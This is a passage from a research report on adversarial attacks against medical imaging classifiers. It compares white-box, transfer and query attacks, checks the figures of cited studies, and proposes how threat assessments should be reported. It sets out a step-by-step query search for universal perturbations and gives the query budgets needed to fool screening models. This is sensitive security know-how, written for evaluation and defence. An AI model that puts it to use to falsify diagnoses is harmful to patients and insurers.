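| CW | 24.8% | 15.9% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| PGD | 23.5% | 34.4% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Momentum | 35.4% | 35.2% | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Momentum with variance tuning | 40.8% | 28.5% | 45.8% | 58.7% |
| SMIA | 20.1% | 36.3% | 84.2% | 80.8% |
| LatAtk | 56.9% | 38.1% | 90.0% | 87.4% |

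The seven-class skin results best support the objection that low transfer rates come from weak attacks, since LatAtk more than doubled PGD's rate on the same networks. With two classes, LatAtk led SMIA by less than two points. On fundus photographs, even FGSM exceeded 78%, which left stronger attacks less room to improve. Momentum didn't help consistently either, and on the five-class retinal task its average was seven points below PGD's.

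The paper has no white-box results. It defines the success rate for the case where surrogate and target are the same model, but its tables contain only pairs of different models, so readers can't calculate a transfer gap from them.

#### How far to trust the rates

The success formula counts only images whose originals the surrogate classified correctly, and divides by the number of all adversarial images. If every test image was attacked, the rate can't exceed the surrogate's clean accuracy. DenseNet's accuracy on the retinal task was 81.7%, but the reported rates for perturbations computed on it include 92.0% (LatAtk against ResNet-50) and 94.5% (SMIA against VGG-16). Most of the five-class retinal rates correspond to a whole number of the 366 test images. The rates are therefore probably plain error rates over the whole test set, including the 13% to 18% of images that the targets misclassified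 even without an attack.

If all the rates work this way, the conversion used for Finlayson and colleagues' results gives minimum success rates of roughly 88% for LatAtk and 77% for PGD on the retinal task. On the seven-class skin task, it gives 52% for LatAtk, 28% for momentum, 14% for PGD and 9% for FGSM. Removing clean errors increases LatAtk's relative advantage on skin images.

The researchers also seem to have tested some baselines on validation images and others on test images. On the seven-class skin task, every rate for FGSM, PGD and SMIA matches a whole number out of 192, and every rate for CW and momentum matches one out of 1,504. The batch size was 32, and 192 and 1,504 are the most images that whole batches can cover in the validation set of 194 and the test set of 1,512. With 192 images, PGD's rate has a standard error of about three percentage points. That is far too small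 to explain LatAtk's lead, but it makes the difference between PGD and momentum less certain.

The variance-tuning results look like a mistake. On the seven-class skin task, the attack's transfer rate is 57.81% against ResNet-50 and 41.34% against DenseNet, whichever of the three surrogates is used. Real transfer rates would be unlikely to match to two decimals across different surrogates.

The perturbation budget is also uncertain, because the paper sets the limit at 0.01 in its general settings and at 0.1 in its comparison of attacks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these limits equal 2.55 and 25.5 steps on a 255-step scale, so the change could be barely visible or obvious.

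It is also unclear which part of LatAtk causes the improvement. The researchers report lower success after removing either the lesion mask or the texture constraint, which is surprising because both only restrict the attacker. They didn't remove the class-activation loss, so its effect on transfer is unknown. The segmentation network was also trained on outlines of skin lesions, and the paper doesn't describe similar training for fundus photographs.

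#### What the surrogates and targets shared

All four networks started from ImageNet weights and, as far as the paper describes, trained on the same medical images with the same settings, so only the architecture differed. In Bortsova and colleagues' experiments, shared pretraining alone was enough for FGSM and PGD to severely degrade fundus classifiers of another architecture, so high success rates on APTOS are to be expected.

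*On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) criticises this kind of test in general. It finds that most papers on transfer use models with overlapping training data, and argues that this misrepresents how strong the attacks would be for an attacker who doesn't know the training data. *LatAtk* leaves attackers who know neither the architecture nor the training data to future work.

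### A momentum attack with both measurements

Li's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Research on Adversarial Attacks and Enhancing Defense Capabilities*, provides the white-box figures for the momentum attack that *LatAtk* lacks. Li fine-tuned pretrained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 networks to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays, then computed the attack on each network and tested the altered images on both.

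| Attack computed on | Accuracy of ResNet-50 | Accuracy of DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.86% | 96.03% |
| ResNet-50 | 39.83% | 73.62% |
| DenseNet-121 | 72.76% | 0.00% |

On DenseNet-121, white-box success was 100% and transfer success was at least 23%, so the gap was at most 77 percentage points. On ResNet-50, white-box success was at least 58% and transfer success at least 24%. Both networks started from pretrained weights and were trained on the same images, and the attack was designed to transfer. Most of the adversarial images still failed on the other network, although Li calls them highly transferable.

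Weak attacks only partly explain the low transfer rates. The attack on ResNet-50 was weak even in the white-box setting compared with that of Finlayson and colleagues, who reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on X-rays to zero. The attack on DenseNet-121 had the maximum possible success on its own surrogate but transferred to only about a quarter of the images. Li's description gives no perturbation budget, so a larger one might have raised that share.

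The accuracy of 72.76% is also suspicious because 422 of the 580 test images showed pneumonia, so a network that labelled every image "pneumonia" would have exactly this accuracy. A single-step white-box attack on the same ResNet-50 also left it at 72.76%, which makes a coincidence less likely. If the network did label every image "pneumonia", the transferred attack produced a false alarm for every healthy X-ray and didn't hide a single case of pneumonia. The thesis doesn't list the errors by class.

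### Adversarially trained surrogates

An attacker can also keep the same attack and choose a better surrogate. *Defense That Attacks*, from December 2025, tested adversarially trained surrogates on everyday photographs from ImageNet. The researchers used four small networks as surrogates to attack eight larger ones, with an ordinary and an adversarially trained version of each network. Their attack averages the surrogate's gradient over 20 copies of the photograph, from nearly black to full brightness, and adds momentum. The budget was 16/255, and each result covers 2,000 photographs and 32 pairs of models.

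| Surrogates | Accuracy of ordinary targets | Minimum success | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets | Minimum success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 78.3% | – | 64.3% | – |
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 58% | 48.1% | 25% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 66% | 13.2% | 80% |

The clean accuracies in the first row are averages over the eight targets, and the success rates are calculated from these averages. Attacks made with adversarially trained surrogates succeeded more often against both kinds of target, but only by about eight points against ordinary targets.

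Adversarially trained surrogates lost their advantage when the ordinary surrogate came from the same model family as the target. Attacks generated on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for attacks generated on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121. The same was true within the EfficientNet family and for vision transformers. An attacker who can guess the target's family may therefore do better with an ordinary surrogate.

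By contrast, *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026), released a month earlier, compared ten defended surrogates on small colour photographs and found that their robustness did not predict how well their perturbations transferred to other defended models. The correlations for nine attacks lay between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten surrogates, a correlation must reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

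That finding is compatible with *Defense That Attacks*, because whether a surrogate has a defence is a separate question from how strong the defence is. But the results for ordinary targets conflict. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks from ordinary surrogates raised the error of ordinary targets by 33 percentage points on average, while attacks from defended surrogates raised it by only 5 to 8. Their perturbation budget was 4/255, a quarter of the budget in *Defense That Attacks*. The surrogates in *Defense That Attacks* had also trained against very small perturbations (2/255), and earlier work on photographs suggests that a little adversarial training helps transfer while too much harms it.

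Neither study answers the question for medical models, which often have fewer classes and less training data, and often share ImageNet starting weights. A direct test would add an adversarially trained surrogate to an experiment like Li's and change nothing else.

### Query attacks that use the model's scores

A query attack is score-based if the target returns a number for each diagnosis, and label-only if it returns just the final diagnosis. Label-only attacks are harder because most small changes to the image don't change the returned diagnosis.

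*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) names two well-known query attacks, ZOO and Square Attack. ZOO estimates the gradient by making small changes to the image. Square Attack is designed to use fewer queries.

Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, used scores to build a universal perturbation. Their method is a hill-climbing search:

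1. Start with no perturbation and a set of images.
2. Pick a smooth wave pattern at random and add a small amount of it to the perturbation, scaling the result back if it exceeds the budget.
3. Submit all the images with the new perturbation. Keep the change if the model's total confidence in its original answers has fallen.
4. If it has not, try subtracting the pattern instead.
5. Repeat with another pattern, up to 5,000 times.

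They tested it on classifiers for seven types of skin lesion, for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and for four retinal conditions in optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. All the networks started from ImageNet weights. They measured success by the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted label changes. This includes changes from a wrong label to the right one, so it isn't quite the attack success rate used elsewhere.

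The query-built perturbation fooled an Inception-v3 model on 78.8% of new skin images, compared with 13.6% for random noise of the same size. A white-box universal perturbation from an earlier study by the same group had fooled that model about 90% of the time. The roughly 11-point difference may overstate the benefit of access to the weights, because the white-box perturbation was built from 7,000 images and the query-built one from 1,000.

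In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, the group's white-box perturbations, made from everyday photographs, fooled the same skin model about 80% of the time. An attacker with medical images and access to the model's scores therefore did about as well as one with the weights but no medical images.

#### How many queries it took

Koga and Takemoto don't report the total number of queries, but their settings imply 5 to 10 million single-image queries for the skin images. Each of the 5,000 rounds tests one or two versions of the perturbation on all 1,000 images. The same calculation gives 4 to 8 million queries for the 800 OCT images and 1 to 2 million for the 200 X-rays. At one answer per second, 5 million queries would take 58 days.

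Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries matters little for a universal perturbation, because the attacker can reuse it on any number of images without further queries. Reuse does reduce the average number of queries per image, but the attacker must first complete the search. Whether a clinical system would allow that is a question for the threat assessment.

Searching with fewer images takes fewer queries but is less successful. With 100 skin images, which required 0.5 to 1 million queries, the fooling rate on new images was above 50% for Inception-v3 and VGG-16 but about 30% for ResNet-50. With 500 images, it was above 60% for all three.

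#### Where the attack failed

On chest X-rays the fooling rate stopped at around 50%. The perturbation made the networks label nearly every image "pneumonia", and half the test images already had that label, so only the other half could change. The white-box perturbations reached about 80% because they also changed some labels from "pneumonia" to "normal".

The same one-sidedness is clearer in the targeted attacks. Each cell in the table gives the share of images that received the attacker's chosen label, with the share under random noise after the slash.

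| Chosen label | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin: melanoma | 60.9% / 10.4% | 81.2% / 10.6% | 79.0% / 7.7% |
| Skin: harmless mole | 63.8% / 64.8% | 76.0% / 66.6% | 80.0% / 72.4% |
| OCT: abnormal new blood vessels | 92.2% / 25.2% | 93.5% / 24.8% | 97.9% / 24.6% |
| OCT: normal | 27.3% / 27.2% | 28.6% / 28.3% | 25.1% / 26.5% |
| X-ray: pneumonia | 91.8% / 45.9% | 97.6% / 42.4% | 97.1% / 48.5% |
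| X-ray: normal | 67.1% / 54.4% | 53.8% / 57.6% | 97.4% / 51.5% |

Attacks meant to make a model falsely detect disease succeeded on every model. Attacks meant to make diseased retinas look normal did no better than random noise on any of the three models, although white-box attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. X-rays were an exception for VGG-16, which classified almost all of them as normal after the attack.

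Koga and Takemoto suggest two reasons for the failures. The search has less information than a white-box attack, and the model already gives the common label high scores in an unbalanced collection, so the search has little room to raise them. The second reason may apply to harmless moles, which make up most of the skin images, but it can't explain the OCT failures because those classes were equally common. Perhaps a single added pattern can imitate the signs of disease more easily than it can cancel signs that differ from patient to patient.

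### Query attacks that use only the label

Koga and Takemoto did not test a label-only attack. They justify their focus on scores by arguing that clinicians need confidence scores to decide whether to trust a result. If a product hides the scores, the attacker has to start with an image so heavily altered that the model already misclassifies it, then move it towards the original while keeping the wrong label. The altered image is always misclassified, so the useful measure is how close it gets to the original within a given number of queries.

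Li compared three such attacks on a DenseNet-121 for chest X-rays. OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is nearest. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the boundary from nearby labels, then jumps along it. Li's own version, GBBA, corrects that estimate when it conflicts with the direction of the original image. The table gives the median ℓ2 norm of the perturbation.

| Queries per image | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
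|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 38.84 | 35.84 | 32.59 | 27.37 |
| HopSkipJump | 32.59 | 13.96 | 6.87 | 3.89 |
| GBBA | 29.55 | 10.39 | 4.49 | 2.22 |

These lengths are easier to interpret as a typical change per number. The network's input has 150,528 numbers (224 × 224 pixels with three channels), so dividing each length by the square root of that, about 388, gives the typical change. If the intensities run from 0 to 1, GBBA's median perturbation is equivalent to changing every number by 19 steps on the 8-bit scale after 1,000 queries, 7 after 5,000 and 1.5 after 20,000. The attack therefore adds obvious noise to images when it is limited to few queries. With 20,000, the changes are about as small on average as those in many white-box tests, though some pixels may change much more.

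After 20,000 queries, GBBA's perturbations had a median ℓ2 length of 2.22, so its success rate at that budget was 50%.

The label-only results can't be compared directly with the thesis's gradient attacks on X-rays. Li divided the images differently for the label-only test, so the target was a different trained copy of the model, and the two kinds of attack limited the perturbation in different ways. Koga and Takemoto report white-box and query results for their skin model, but no transfer result.

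A test that combined all three would use one target, one set of images and one perturbation budget, and plot the success rate against the number of queries. If the attacker starts from a perturbation made on a surrogate, the success rate at zero queries is the transfer rate, and the curve should approach the white-box rate as the queries increase.

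## What a realistic threat assessment should report

A threat assessment should report how badly a model can fail against the best-informed attacker and, separately, how likely a given attacker is to succeed. White-box tests help estimate the worst case, while transfer and query tests help estimate the chance of success if someone attacks. No laboratory test can measure how likely someone is to attack. Researchers disagree about which kind of test matters more.

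### The case for worst-case tests

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues for testing defences against an attacker who knows everything about how they work. It relies on Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design is public. Designs leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails. A white-box result also covers weaker attackers, whereas a model that has only withstood transfer attacks may fail once attackers have a better surrogate model.

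Worst-case tests are useful even if nobody attacks the system. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, while a search designed to cause failures may find one quickly.

The main objection to white-box tests is that nearly all ordinary medical classifiers fail them, so the result doesn't help a hospital choose between two products. Protecting a classifier can also make it less accurate on unaltered images, and Carlini and colleagues accept that this loss may be too great if attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors are not serious.

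Suppose a defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images by $c$ points and raises it on attacked images by $b$ points. If attackers alter a share $\pi$ of all images, the defence improves overall accuracy only when

$$\pi b > (1-\pi)\,c , \quad\text{that is,}\quad \pi > \frac{c}{b+c} .$$

With $c = 2$ and $b = 30$, attackers would have to alter more than 6% of all images. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, $b$ is multiplied by ten and the threshold falls to 0.7%, which in a screening programme would still mean one altered image in every 150.

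### The case for realistic attackers

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found no compelling example of a real product that someone would have reason to attack and where the altered input would have to be indistinguishable from the original. In the stop sign example that researchers often use, a vandal who wants to fool self-driving cars can knock the sign over instead of altering its appearance. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and waits for the model to make a mistake. A defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier.

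A similarly crude attack, drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, caused an error in a well-known defended classifier of handwritten digits after a median of six queries. The attack used no knowledge of the weights or training data.

A dishonest clinic could also use cruder methods, such as submitting another patient's photograph or entering a false diagnostic code. Bortsova and colleagues argue, however, that altering the image could be harder to detect than altering the code. A substituted photograph might also fail to match the patient's earlier ones, whereas a perturbed photograph still shows the patient's own eye.

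An insurer's reviewer never sees the unaltered image, so the altered one only has to look like a normal fundus photograph. The attacker may therefore be able to use a much larger perturbation budget than most studies allow. A realistic attacker knows less about the model than a white-box attacker but can sometimes change the image more, so a transfer test at a very small $\epsilon$ can underestimate them.

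*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined what attackers do in practice. It used data from a cybersecurity company's working detector of phishing websites, which gave uncertain results for about 9,000 samples in July 2022. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

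The sample contains only pages near the detector's decision boundary. Gradient attacks can push an image far past the boundary, as in Finlayson and colleagues' white-box test, where the models ended up fully confident in their wrong answers. The sample would have missed a phishing page made that way. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their answer about whether real attackers compute gradients.

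They also point out that a model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and a spammer has to get past all of them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, likewise criticise the habit of studying models in isolation. In a clinic, the other layers might include a quality check on the photograph and a human grader who reviews some of the results.

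Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, disagrees with part of it. He argues that a model's security also depends on whether its errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared with other models. Transfer tests measure the last of these. He also thinks it is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

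The two positions overlap, since Carlini and colleagues also want any defence justified by security to address a realistic attacker. A company that claims its model is robust should have to report white-box results, because one successful attack refutes the claim. A hospital that wants to know how exposed it is also needs transfer and query results.

### Who could have the weights

Fenaux and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic against most real systems because companies guard their models closely. This is plausible for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. Even then, some employees can copy the weights, though they can't necessarily alter a patient's images. Many hospital staff handle the images but have no access to the weights.

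Model weights are easier to steal when the product runs on the hospital's own computers, because they are stored there, perhaps encrypted. Hospital security is often poor. Bortsova and colleagues cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images on over 2,000 unprotected servers in 67 countries. These were images rather than models, but an attacker could also use such images to train a surrogate if labels were available.

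A product may also be built on public weights. If the developer uses a published model unchanged, anyone can run a white-box attack on it. If the developer fine-tunes all the weights, the attacker has the original model but not the finished one, and must transfer the attack from a closely related model. If the developer adds a small private classifier to an unchanged public foundation model, the attacker lacks only the classifier, and a threat assessment should treat this as close to white-box access.

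### Who could query the model

Whether an attacker could realistically make enough queries depends on who runs the software. Li's label-only attack needed 20,000 queries per image for its smallest perturbations. A practice that sends an insurer 50 photographs a day would take 400 days to submit that many, and the insurer would have a record of each one. A clinic with its own screening device could run altered copies of the same photograph all night, unless the device limits repeated use or accepts images only from its own camera.

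The number of queries is also an incomplete measure of an attacker's effort. Apruzzese and colleagues studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing, and query counts leave out the time it took to acquire that knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues also collected 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of these figures included human work.

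The table gives four attackers who might have a reason to manipulate a diagnosis.

| Attacker | Images they can alter | Access to the model | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief or insider with the model file | None without separate access to images | Weights | White-box |
| Clinic that runs the software itself | Its own patients' | Many queries, and perhaps the file | Query, or white-box if the clinic can extract the weights |
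| Practice that sends claims to an insurer | Its own patients' | A few slow answers | Transfer |
| Intruder in a hospital's image archive | Many patients' | None | Transfer |

### Has anyone attacked a deployed imaging system?

As of October 2026, there seems to be no public report of anyone maliciously using an adversarial perturbation against a deployed medical imaging system. The evidence for this is thin, because the published searches are older and cover AI in general. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still cites them for the lack of concrete evidence of such attacks in that field.

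*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" attacks, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One problem it identifies is that academics carried out some of these attacks on production systems without malice. Such cases show that an attack is possible, but not who would want to carry it out.

A lack of reports could also mean that successful attacks went unnoticed, because an altered X-ray looks like an unaltered one and the wrong result looks like an ordinary mistake. A hospital could check for alterations by comparing the file the scanner produced with the file the model received, for example with a digital signature, but only if it had set this up beforehand. A threat assessment should therefore cover how anyone would have noticed an attack, as well as whether there are reports of one.

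### Keeping design details secret

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to consider whether users have a motive to manipulate the system's output and whether they could alter its input without detection. If both are true, they recommend defences and also making it harder to train a similar surrogate. They suggest that developers limit what they publish about the architecture, the starting weights and the training data, including the mix of patients and scanners. They also suggest that developers consider avoiding standard architectures, pretraining and public data, as long as performance doesn't fall much. They oppose keeping the evaluation methods and data secret, because secrecy would make it harder to ensure that the system is safe.

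Their own measurements provide some support, since the damage to their pretrained fundus models depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. But the most damaging surrogates started from ImageNet weights, which most attackers would use anyway, so hiding that the target also started from them gives little protection. Not using those weights for the target might give more.

Carlini and colleagues say a defence can reasonably depend on a secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't work it out from queries. A password can meet both conditions, but a model's architecture fails the first because replacing it would require the developer to train and validate a new model. Keeping the design secret may therefore delay an attacker, but it shouldn't count as evidence of robustness.

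Hiding the details of a defence may not protect it from transferred attacks either. Wang and colleagues tested purifiers, which try to clean an image before it reaches the classifier. They computed attacks on everyday photographs using one purifier, then tried them on systems with other purifiers. The attacks succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The attacker had the classifier that all the systems used, so the rate would probably be lower if the classifier were also private.

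#### How much does openness cost?

In a November 2025 paper, Fenaux and colleagues modelled the conflict between transparency and security as a game. The defender uses either an ordinary model or one defended against adversarial examples, and the attacker chooses an ordinary or a defended surrogate. The payoffs come from their experiments on everyday photographs. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under one of the nine attacks, including mistakes it would make without an attack.

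| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

If the defender openly uses a defended model, the attacker chooses a defended surrogate and the error rate is 36.4%. If the defender keeps the choice secret, the defender's best strategy is to use the ordinary model 21.5% of the time. The error rate is then 36.1% whichever surrogate the attacker picks, about 0.3 percentage points lower than when the choice is open.

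Across nine attacks and two photo datasets, transparency left the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases, by at most 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, the loss was 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on the other dataset. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security, which is true in their game, but the effect is small.

The disadvantage of openness also depends on assuming that an open defender must always use the same kind of model. A defender could instead announce the 21.5% and keep secret only which model handles each image. The attacker's success rate would still be 36.1%, so publishing the policy would not help the attacker. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret because the defender draws a new one each time.

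The game covers only whether the target has a defence. It doesn't show what a developer of medical software would lose by naming the architecture or training data, and nobody seems to have measured this for a deployed product.

Secrecy about the training data does more certain harm, because a hospital needs to know which patients and scanners the data covered to judge whether the product will work for its own patients. Failures on patients unlike those in the training data are a known problem, while no attacks on such products have been documented, so the hospital's need should usually come first. The developer can still keep the weights private and give a regulator the remaining details in confidence.

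### What official texts require

A 2022 US law, quoted by the law firm Hogan Lovells, requires manufacturers of internet-connected medical devices to "demonstrate reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure". The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), gives recommendations on device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before a device goes on sale. The FDA issued this version in February 2026, mainly to match new rules on quality management. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, the FDA used its procedure for Level 2 guidance, which is for existing practice and minor changes. The new version is therefore unlikely to have introduced a new kind of test for AI models.

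FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is more specific to AI, but it was still a draft in July 2026, and an FDA list of planned guidance puts it in the lower-priority group. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short public summary of a model and its performance. Model cards encourage disclosure, which could conflict with the advice to reveal less about the design.

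Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats developers should address where appropriate. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026), the Omnibus moved the start dates of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The later date should apply to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

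NIST's taxonomy of attacks, the source of some of this report's definitions, is voluntary. It provides a common vocabulary for an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities but doesn't set a test that a product has to pass.

None of these texts seems to call for separate white-box and transfer results. A manufacturer could therefore test only transfer attacks from a badly matched surrogate and present the low success rate as evidence of security. A researcher could also present a white-box rate as the risk to patients. Asking for both rates on the same images would prevent both problems.

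### A reporting table

The table below lists what a vulnerability claim should include. The last column applies this list to one result from Bortsova and colleagues, in which the developer has few private photographs and the attacker has many different ones. This is one of the more realistic tests of an outsider's attack on retinopathy screening, but it still leaves several rows empty.

| Item | What to state | Retinopathy example |
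|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any error, or a particular wrong diagnosis | Any error |
| Access | Weights, number and type of queries, and where the attacker can alter the image | No weights or queries; the altered image goes directly into the network |
| Surrogate and target | Differences in training data, architecture and starting weights | Different architectures and different photographs from one collection; both start from ImageNet weights |
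| Budget and visibility | ε with its intensity scale, and who judged the images | 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1 (2.55/255); almost imperceptible to the study's first authors |
| Clean performance | AUC, and accuracy at the clinical threshold | AUC 0.88; no accuracy given |
| Denominator | Which images count | AUC over the whole test set of about 10,600 images; no success rate |
| White-box result | Same target, images, budget and metric as for transfer | No result |
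| Transfer result | Each attack and surrogate separately, then the average | Average AUC 0.45 |
| Query result | Success against the number of queries | No result |
| Noise control | The same budget without the surrogate's information | No result for these models; little effect on fundus models trained from scratch |
| Uncertainty | Variation between images and between trained models | No interval |
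| Clinical consequence | Missed disease and false alarms at the clinical threshold | Unknown |

The missing threshold matters most to a clinic, because an AUC of 0.45 alone doesn't show how many people with referable disease the model would fail to refer.

#### When there are several attacks

Carlini and colleagues recommend measuring success per image, counting an image as a success if any of the tested attacks fools the model on it. If two attacks each succeed on 40% of images, and both succeed on the same 20%, the combined success rate is 60%.

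The combined rate is the right measure for a white-box attacker, who can test both attacks offline and use whichever works. A transfer attacker who can't query the target doesn't know which altered image will succeed, so with only one submission per patient, they can expect a 40% success rate. A report should therefore give the combined rate for white-box attacks and the rate of each separate attack for transfer.

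#### Uncertainty

A transfer rate of 40% on 500 images has a standard error of about two percentage points, which accounts only for variation in the choice of images. If five surrogates trained in the same way had rates of 25%, 35%, 40%, 45% and 55%, the average would still be 40%, but its standard error would be five points. An attacker who trains a single surrogate could get a rate anywhere in that range, or outside it.

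A threat assessment should report a separate confidence interval for the difference between white-box and transfer success rates. Attacks on the same images produce paired results, so researchers should calculate the difference for each image, then the uncertainty of the average difference. Treating the two rates as independent usually gives the wrong interval.

### Rewriting a headline

A press release about the retinopathy example might say:

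> Invisible changes defeat AI screening for diabetic retinopathy.

A version that matches the evidence is longer:

> In a laboratory test on one public collection of retinal photographs, subtle changes to the images lowered the average AUC of two research models from 0.88 to 0.45. The attacker computed the changes on another network that also started from ImageNet weights, without access to the models' own weights or training images.

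"Invisible" became "subtle" because no clinicians took part in a blinded test. "AI screening" became "two research models" because the study didn't test a commercial product or a clinic's whole procedure, which might include a human grader. The new version also mentions the shared starting weights because the study found much weaker transfer when only one of the two models was pretrained. It gives no success rate because the study doesn't have one.

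### Why not a single risk score?

If an assessment ends by multiplying guessed probabilities, the result can look like a measurement. Suppose an assessor guesses that there is a 1% chance per year that someone wants to attack a clinic's software, a 20% chance that they get the access they need, a 50% chance that the attack works and a 40% chance that nobody notices. The product is 0.04% per year.

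Only the 50% success rate could come from an experiment. An assessor who reported the uncertainty in each factor might give ranges of 0.1% to 10% for motive, 5% to 50% for access, 20% to 90% for success and 10% to 80% for going unnoticed. The product then ranges from 0.0001% to 3.6%, a 36,000-fold difference that the single figure of 0.04% does not show.

Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer when the factors are related. Suppose one hospital has a 2% chance of being attacked, and an attack there would succeed 90% of the time. Another has no chance of being attacked, but an attack there would succeed 10% of the time. Multiplying the average chance of an attack (1%) by the average success rate (50%) gives a risk of 0.5%. The true average risk is 0.9%, because the attacker prefers the hospital that is easier to attack. Attackers also change their plans when a defender closes one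 route, so even a good estimate can soon be out of date.

Published forecasts are not a reliable substitute for these guesses. Bortsova and colleagues cite a market report which predicted that, through 2022, 30% of cyberattacks on AI systems would use adversarial examples, poisoned training data or stolen models. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database around the end of that period, they found no incidents involving adversarial examples. The database may have missed some, and the forecast also covered other attacks, but the search result does not support using 30% in a formula.

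A more useful assessment keeps the attackers separate and gives a conditional result for each. For the practice that sends claims to an insurer, it could report the share of photographs on which a transfer attack from a pretrained surrogate would succeed if the practice can submit altered files. It would also describe the evidence on motive and access in words, giving a numerical range only where data support one. The insurer can then see which condition matters most and change it, for example by accepting only files signed by the camera.
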